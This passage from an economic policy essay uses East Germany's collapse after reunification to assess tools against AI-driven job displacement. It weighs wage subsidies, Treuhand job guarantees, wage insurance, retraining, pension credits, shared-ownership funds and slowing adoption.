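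The model probably overstates the effect of crowding because it keeps retraining capacity fixed, while governments can add courses within a year or two, as Germany did in 1991. But it also assumes that retrained workers always find a job at some wage, and many East Germans did not.

The speed of job loss probably matters more than any other difference, because it determines whether the East German evidence is relevant at all. If AI displaced 53,000 Germans a year, the effect on the country would be barely noticeable, and studies of ordinary plant closures would be a better guide to what happened to those workers. East Germany would be more relevant if the alarming forecasts were right, as one of very few peacetime examples of something similar happening to workers in a rich country.

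### Learning from one case

Germany reunified only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened with a slower monetary union or smaller transfers. Researchers have used two main substitutes for this missing comparison, and both have serious faults.

Reunification also changed West Germany, the obvious comparison for the East. Western firms gained millions of customers, western taxpayers paid for the transfers, and a million easterners moved west within about two years. If the West boomed partly because the East collapsed, a simple comparison of the two exaggerates how badly the East did.

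Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary also left central planning, and Peters (2019) argues in *Der Westen des Ostens* that only comparison with such countries can show which eastern German experiences were general and which were specific to the region. Eurozine's *The price of unity* uses Poland and the Czech Republic to argue that western decisions in 1990 caused the crisis, which Germans had blamed on the socialist legacy. But those countries kept their own currencies, had lower wages, received far less money from abroad and had no rich labour market that their citizens were free to join. With only three countries and at least as many differences, the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered.

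Many of the best studies avoid these problems by comparing East Germans with each other, for example laid-off workers with people who kept their jobs. Suppose the collapse lowered trust by 10 percentage points among all easterners and by another 7 among those who lost a job. A comparison within the East would show only the 7-point difference. These studies are therefore fairly reliable on who suffered more, but much less reliable on the question that matters more for AI, which is how much a whole society suffers when a third of its jobs disappear.

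Erard (2026), in *The Political Cost of Careless Industrial Change*, connects the Treuhand years with today's automation but refuses to draw "a naive comparison" between the Treuhand and OpenAI, at least until something has collapsed. That caution is sensible for predictions, but it is a weaker objection to using East Germany to learn what can go wrong.

The table lists these differences and those from earlier sections. The last column gives the mistake someone would probably make by expecting AI to follow the East German pattern.

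| | East Germany after 1990 | Fast AI displacement | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A richer region | The same country, perhaps from higher output | Too optimistic at first |
| Destination | A working economy next door | Unknown | Too optimistic |
| Duration | One shock and its after-effects | Possibly one wave after another | Too optimistic |
| Speed | Months | A few years to several decades | Too pessimistic, unless the shortest forecasts are right |
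| Location | A whole region | Spread across the country | Too pessimistic about towns |
| Output | Fell by about 30% | Probably rises | Too pessimistic |
| Pay cuts | Could have saved some jobs for good | Mostly delay the loss | Too optimistic |
| Skills | Experience lost value, certificates kept it | Beginners suffer first, certificates may fail | Looking at the wrong workers |
| Benefits | Rose to western levels, close to many eastern wages | AI could push wages down towards benefits | Little, if wages fall |
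| Retraining | Short courses helped, and the West gave some guidance | No similar guide to future jobs | Too optimistic |
| Migration | The young could go west | Few unaffected places with good pay | Too optimistic |
| Pensions | Western contributors filled the gap | Fewer wages to collect contributions from | Too optimistic |
| Politics | A public agency and western buyers to blame | Private firms with visible profits | Could be either |

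## What transition policy can take from the comparison

The German government used some of the tools that a country might use against mass displacement by AI, but not others that economists urged on it. It wrote job guarantees into the contracts for selling state firms and paid for training on an enormous scale. It did not subsidise wages across the East, top up the pay of people who moved to worse jobs, or give easterners shares in the firms where they had worked. Evidence on those policies has to come from other countries or from reasoning about what would probably have happened if Germany had tried them.

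### A wage subsidy that shrinks

In 1991, George Akerlof and his colleagues proposed a wage subsidy designed to phase out automatically. The state would pay a large part of every eastern worker's labour cost. The payment would shrink as wages rose and, according to Perry, disappear as eastern productivity improved.

It matters that the subsidy shrinks as eastern wages rise, because if the state paid a fixed share of wages, it would also pay for most of every pay rise the unions won. The table compares the two designs, with the western wage set at 100. The fixed subsidy pays 75 percent of the eastern wage, and the shrinking one pays 75 percent of the gap between eastern and western wages. The shrinking rule is hypothetical, and it pays the same amount as the fixed subsidy when eastern pay is half the western level, as it was in 1991.

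| Eastern wage | Firm's cost, fixed subsidy | Firm's cost, shrinking subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 70 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 100 |

When pay rises from 50 to 60, the firm's cost goes up by 2.5 under the fixed subsidy and by 17.5 under the shrinking one. Under the shrinking subsidy, unions would have seen jobs disappear after each large pay rise, which might have made them more cautious.

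The economists David Begg and Richard Portes also called in spring 1991 for a temporary subsidy on all eastern wages that would replace every other subsidy. In a later paper, *Eastern Germany Since Unification*, they thought events had strengthened their case. Germany subsidised capital instead. Sinn calculates that grants and tax breaks pushed the cost of capital for a typical investment in industrial equipment to minus 5.1 percent. A project that lost 5.1 percent of the invested money every year could therefore compete with a normal investment elsewhere.

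The government probably had several reasons to refuse a wage subsidy. The bill would have been large and visible, and the subsidy would have kept hopeless plants open. The western unions and employers who set eastern wages did not want cheap competition from the East. Politicians could also doubt that anyone would ever end the subsidy.

The subsidy might have cost less than it appeared to. Akerlof and his colleagues expected it to raise the share of viable jobs from 8 percent to 75 or 80 percent. Suppose a worker who earns 50 a year pays 15 in taxes and contributions, and would receive 30 in benefits if unemployed. For every 100 jobs, the state would then have spent about 2,400 a year with the subsidy and about 2,600 without it, after subtracting the taxes and contributions it collected.

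AI would change this calculation, because most jobs would survive without help. If AI threatened 10 jobs in 100 and the same subsidy saved 8 of them, the state would spend about 3,300 more than if it did nothing, or eight times a worker's yearly pay for each job saved. A smaller subsidy for threatened occupations would waste less, but different measures of AI exposure identify different occupations as threatened.

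The subsidy would also save jobs only temporarily. In the earlier example of the clerk who writes reports, the machine's cost fell by 30 percent a year. Paying three-quarters of the clerk's wage would delay the switch to AI by nearly four years, and after that the state would have to pay still more to keep the job. A subsidy for hiring displaced workers makes more sense, since the money would go to jobs that people are moving into.

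### Job guarantees in the Treuhand's contracts

Buyers of East German firms often promised to keep a certain number of jobs, and the Treuhand accepted lower prices in return. *Committing to Grow* (Akcigit, Alp and colleagues, 2023) studies 18,235 of these contracts, covering more than 900,000 jobs. A typical promise lasted about three years. *Wie Arbeitsplatzzusagen die Unternehmensdynamiken beeinflussen* (Akcigit, Alp and colleagues, 2024) explains that each promise applied to one plant, so a buyer could not meet it by hiring elsewhere, and that it bound any new owner of the firm. Treuhand staff checked each contract about six times. Buyers who fell short owed an average of €10,768 a year for each missing worker, though the agency sometimes renegotiated.

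Suppose a worker costs a firm €20,000 a year and adds €12,000 to its income. The firm would normally dismiss him and save €8,000, but if it owed a €10,768 penalty for doing so, it would do better to keep him. Many firms seem to have reasoned this way, because a striking number ended up with exactly the workforce they had promised.

The economists relied on differences between the Treuhand's sales officers. Some officers habitually insisted on more jobs than others, and which officer handled a firm was largely a matter of chance. A simple comparison of firms would be misleading, since buyers probably promised more jobs at plants with better prospects.

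In the 2024 version of their paper, Akcigit and colleagues study firms whose buyers had promised to add jobs. Each year, employment at these firms grew about 25 percentage points faster than at other firms, and productivity about 10 points faster. Managers who had to keep extra workers tried to make them productive enough to justify their pay. The weakest firms could afford neither the workers nor the penalties, and the yearly risk of closure rose by 1.1 points.

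The long-run effect is less certain. In the 2024 paper's simulation, employment would have been 15 percent lower after ten years without the promises. Subsidies for raising productivity would have doubled the lasting gain in jobs, but in the 2023 version they cost 5 percent of output and worked more slowly. Both versions treated wages as given. In April 2026, Akcigit and colleagues published a revision that models the whole economy. In that model, the promises reduced unemployment at first, but the gains later reversed and people ended up worse off, because workers stayed in the wrong firms and productivity grew more slowly. The effects on individual firms come from the contracts themselves and are more reliable than either simulation.

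The Treuhand could demand job promises from buyers because it owned the firms. A government facing AI displacement would need something else to offer, such as a subsidy, a public contract or approval for a merger. France obtained a promise of this kind in 2014, when General Electric bought part of the engineering company Alstom and pledged to create 1,000 jobs or pay €50,000 for each one missing. General Electric created only a few dozen and paid about €50 million. If the penalty is lower than the cost of employing someone for several years, a firm can save money by breaking its promise.

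Firms that signed the Treuhand's contracts promised to maintain a set number of jobs rather than to keep particular people, so a firm that failed to replace leavers would break its promise. This feature would suit the present pattern in America and France, where firms keep their staff but hire fewer beginners. Ordinary protection against dismissal does not require firms to replace people who leave.

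The productivity gains are less likely to carry over. In East Germany, a more productive firm could sell more and so needed more workers. A firm that raises its productivity by automating may need fewer workers unless its sales grow a lot. It would also have to compete with new firms that had made no commitments.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade gave those aged 50 or over up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from a $40,000 job to a $32,000 job could get $4,000 a year.

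In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The younger group could get the trade programme's usual training and longer unemployment benefits, but not wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference between the two age groups among workers whose firms had applied to the programme and been rejected. Their data covered 76,500 workers.

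People with access to wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 in total. They earned more mainly because they went back to work sooner, and the economists found no evidence that they settled for lower wages. Extra taxes and lower spending on benefits more than covered the cost. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects on work and pay.

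Other trials were less successful, partly because of their rules. A Canadian experiment offered 75 percent of the lost pay for two years, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. Germany later offered workers over 50 half of the lost pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Few people used the scheme, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job.

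Easterners had no wage insurance in the early 1990s, when men who had to leave a declining occupation lost around 30 percent of their pay. Wage insurance would also have helped where benefits came close to wages. In the earlier example of AI cutting a clerk's pay, her best offer was €1,680 a month, the same as her benefit. Insurance that paid half the gap between that offer and her old wage of €2,800 would add €560, so she would have €2,240 if she took the job.

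*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a case for such policies based on companies' own interests rather than sympathy for workers. In its model, people who lose their jobs spend less at other firms. A company that automates ignores this cost, so companies together automate more than is good for them. The excess shrinks as displaced workers recover more of their lost income. Wage insurance raises the amount the clerk recovers from 60 to 80 percent of her old pay.

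The main objection to wage insurance is that it creates few jobs itself. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that it worked equally well in places with high and low unemployment, but no American district in their data had lost a third of its jobs. They also warn that their cost estimate would not hold if the programme covered many more displaced workers, who would then compete for the same jobs. And if a worker's pay stayed equally far below its old level for fifteen years, replacing half the loss for two years would cover only a fifteenth of the total.

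### Short courses or a new occupation

In East Germany, short courses produced the most consistent gains, while long retraining mostly helped women. Short courses also reach more people, since a thousand training places can serve about 3,500 people a year if courses last 3.4 months, but only about 550 if they last 22 months. In Levy Yeyati's model, where crowded courses push people out of the labour force for good, this difference could matter more than teaching quality.

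But short courses seldom lead to a new occupation. A compromise is to divide a long course into parts of a few months, each with its own certificate, as Germany now does in some occupations. A trainee could stop after one part if a job came up, or change direction if demand for the occupation fell. The certificates would help only if employers recognised them, which a treaty largely ensured for East German qualifications in 1990.

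Apprenticeships leave the forecasting to employers, who take on apprentices in occupations they have already decided they need. They also did best in Jacobs and Canedy's American study, where some of the other apparent successes may only have been pay recovering from a temporary fall. But a government cannot expect employers to provide many apprenticeships when AI is making them hire fewer beginners.

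### Pension credits

A pension credit gives people pension rights for years in which they could not work. German unemployment insurance already provides this, but the means-tested benefit that follows it does not. The hypothetical fitter from the pension example spent four years on that benefit. Crediting him with half a pension point for each of those years would raise his pension by €85 a month, a sixth of the gap between his pension and that of someone who earned the average wage for 45 years.

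Most of the fitter's loss came from nineteen years of low pay, which credits for unemployment do not make up for. Since 2021 Germany has topped up the pensions of people who earned little for at least 33 years. Years of unemployment do not count towards the 33, and the top-up stops at an average of 0.8 pension points a year. The fitter averaged 0.805 points over his 39 years of work, so he would narrowly miss the top-up. A better rule for displaced workers would also credit part of the drop in pay after a layoff, for example for ten years.

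The East German experience suggests it is better to grant pension credits while people are out of work, since the hardship fund for lost GDR entitlements came three decades late and helped few people. Crediting everyone who is unemployed would also mean that officials don't have to decide who lost their job to AI.

Pension credits cost almost nothing at first, so they appeal to the politicians who grant them but are risky for their successors. At today's values, half a point costs about €5,100 over a twenty-year retirement. Giving that to a million people for a year out of work would cost about €5 billion, due decades later. By then, AI might have reduced the wages that fund pensions.

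### Shares for the people who lose

In February 1990 members of the East German civil rights group Democracy Now proposed a trust agency that would hold the state firms on behalf of citizens and protect their right to a share. The treaty on monetary union mentioned a weaker version, in which savers might later receive a share of state property to make up for money they lost in the currency conversion. This depended on something being left over, but the Treuhand ended with a loss of about 16,000 deutsche marks for every East German.

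Some firms were still worth owning, but few easterners had the money to buy them. Dornbusch and Wolf saw the return of property to former owners as another expropriation of easterners, who fell even further behind westerners in wealth. Czechoslovakia sold its citizens cheap vouchers to exchange for shares. Investment funds soon collected most of the vouchers, and some managers stripped firms of their assets, so handing out shares does not guarantee that people will benefit from them.

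Sinn proposed that employees accept smaller wage rises in return for shares in their firm, while people hired later would get the lower wage without shares. Most such shares would have been worth little in East Germany, but under AI they could be worth a lot, because firms profit when work becomes cheaper. But the scheme would give no shares to later hires, who are mostly young, and AI seems to be hurting young workers first. Employees whose savings are all in their firm's shares also risk losing their job and their savings together.

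A broad fund avoids both problems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested one in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and the fund would pay all adults. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money, though the payments are far too small to live on. Under an alternative, the windfall clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

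In the earlier example, AI shifted €6 of every €100 of national income from wages to profits. To collect €6 from profits, which are now €46, a fund would need to own about 13 percent of all companies. At 2.5 percent a year, building that stake would take more than five years, even if every company took part. A government could buy shares faster, but if it waited until investors expected large profits from AI, share prices would already include them.

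Shared ownership is the policy that the differences from East Germany favour most, because AI automation would produce gains to share. It might also reduce anger about who profits. Treuhand sales to westerners seem to have helped the PDS, while sales to firms' own staff did not, though this is thin evidence. The main objection is that a yearly levy of 2.5 percent would reduce investors' returns, and a country that introduced it alone could lose companies to other countries.

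### Slowing down

In early 1990 West Germany's economics minister, Helmut Haussmann, favoured reaching monetary union in stages by 1993. That would have given eastern firms some years to find customers and replace machines, while a weaker ostmark kept their prices low. Kohl chose to complete the union within months, mainly because so many easterners were already leaving.

Sinn still thinks wages converged too fast, and that markets would have equalised pay at a better pace. Dornbusch and Wolf argue that a lower conversion rate would have led to the same wages anyway. That argument applies less well to a separate currency, which could have kept falling as wages rose. But a slower path would also have needed separate wage bargaining and separate benefits, and because people could move west whenever they wanted, it might have led to much more emigration.

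The 2026 proposals concern the development of AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for outside testing of powerful models and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

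These proposals are mostly about safety and would do little for workers directly. In Levy Yeyati's model, the slow and fast paths of adoption differ by about ten years, or roughly forty waits of 90 days. How fast firms replace people with AI matters more for the labour market. Governments could influence that with longer notice periods, a tax on layoffs or a slower rollout in the public sector.

Levy Yeyati's paper offers a reason to tax layoffs. Each person who joins a crowded retraining system lengthens the wait for everyone else, and the firm that dismissed them does not pay for this. At the peak of the displacement, one more layoff costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, and five years later it costs them 0.46 years. If average earnings are €50,000, that is about €64,000 and €23,000. A tax that was high at the peak and then fell would encourage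 firms to spread their cuts over time. Earlier automation gives some support to the idea that gradual change is easier to absorb. According to *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, it spread so slowly over four decades that the labour market absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in labour demand.

The case against slowing AI is also strong. In Levy Yeyati's paper, the faster path is justified if it raises productivity by 7.2 percent, or by 12 percent if people's free time is given no value. Many forecasts for advanced AI are far above both figures. This comparison gives no extra weight to the people who lose their jobs, but a government could compensate them out of the gains. It could also expand retraining instead of slowing AI. The productivity gain needed to justify the faster path falls to 3.4 percent with the most training capacity the paper considers, and rises to as much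 as 9 percent when capacity is scarcer.

Slowing automation also sacrifices more output the longer the slowdown lasts. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models a government that limits automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. The limits reduce output only slightly at first, but output is eventually only a tiny fraction of what full automation could have produced.

A country that slows down alone may lose business to countries that do not, much as East Germany was losing people in 1990. Established companies may also welcome rules that burden new rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

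In East Germany, short-time work gave many factory workers a year or more before they lost their jobs, but this helped little because the state did not use the time to move them into other work. Delaying AI layoffs would also help little unless workers began training or looking for new jobs while still employed.

### Three ways it could go

The policy tools that make sense depend on how AI changes demand for labour. It may slowly shrink a few occupations, quickly displace many people while new kinds of work appear, or permanently reduce the amount of human work employers want to pay for. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

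| Tool | Gradual decline of some occupations | Fast displacement, new jobs appear | Lasting fall in demand for labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | Mostly wasted | Useful for new hires | Would have to grow every year |
| Job guarantees | Rarely needed | Buy two or three years | Delay the loss |
| Wage insurance | Strong | Strong if there are vacancies | Weak |
| Short courses | Strong | Strong, with many more places | Weak |
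| Long courses | Good if an employer wants the trainee | Risky | Weak |
| Pension credits | Cheap | Important | Need money from profits |
| Shares in companies | Optional | Worth starting | Central |
| Slowing adoption | Unnecessary | Most useful here | Buys time at a rising cost |

East Germany resembles the middle case because many jobs disappeared at once and new ones did appear, although too slowly and often in the West. Its evidence is therefore most useful for that case, especially on courses, job guarantees and early retirement. It is much less useful for gradual decline, for which Neffke and colleagues' study of ordinary plant closures is a better guide.

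East German experience gives almost no guidance on a lasting fall in demand for labour, because eastern unemployment eventually came down and West Germany needed workers throughout. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can fully replace earn what AI costs for the same work, so their pay falls in absolute terms as AI becomes cheaper. The fall eventually stops if building AI systems also requires their labour, but continues without end if it requires only other people's. In that second case, wage insurance and training would lead people towards jobs that paid less every year, and only income from sources other than work could maintain their living standards.

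A government cannot know in advance which case it faces, and some tools take years to build. It could legislate now for wage insurance, training places and pension credits to expand automatically once job losses reach a set level. The share of working-age people in regular, unsubsidised jobs would be a better trigger than the registered unemployment rate alone, because early retirement and training would hide many of the losses from the unemployment rate, as they did in East Germany. The share would also show a fall in hiring without layoffs, as long as the government published it separately for people in their early twenties.
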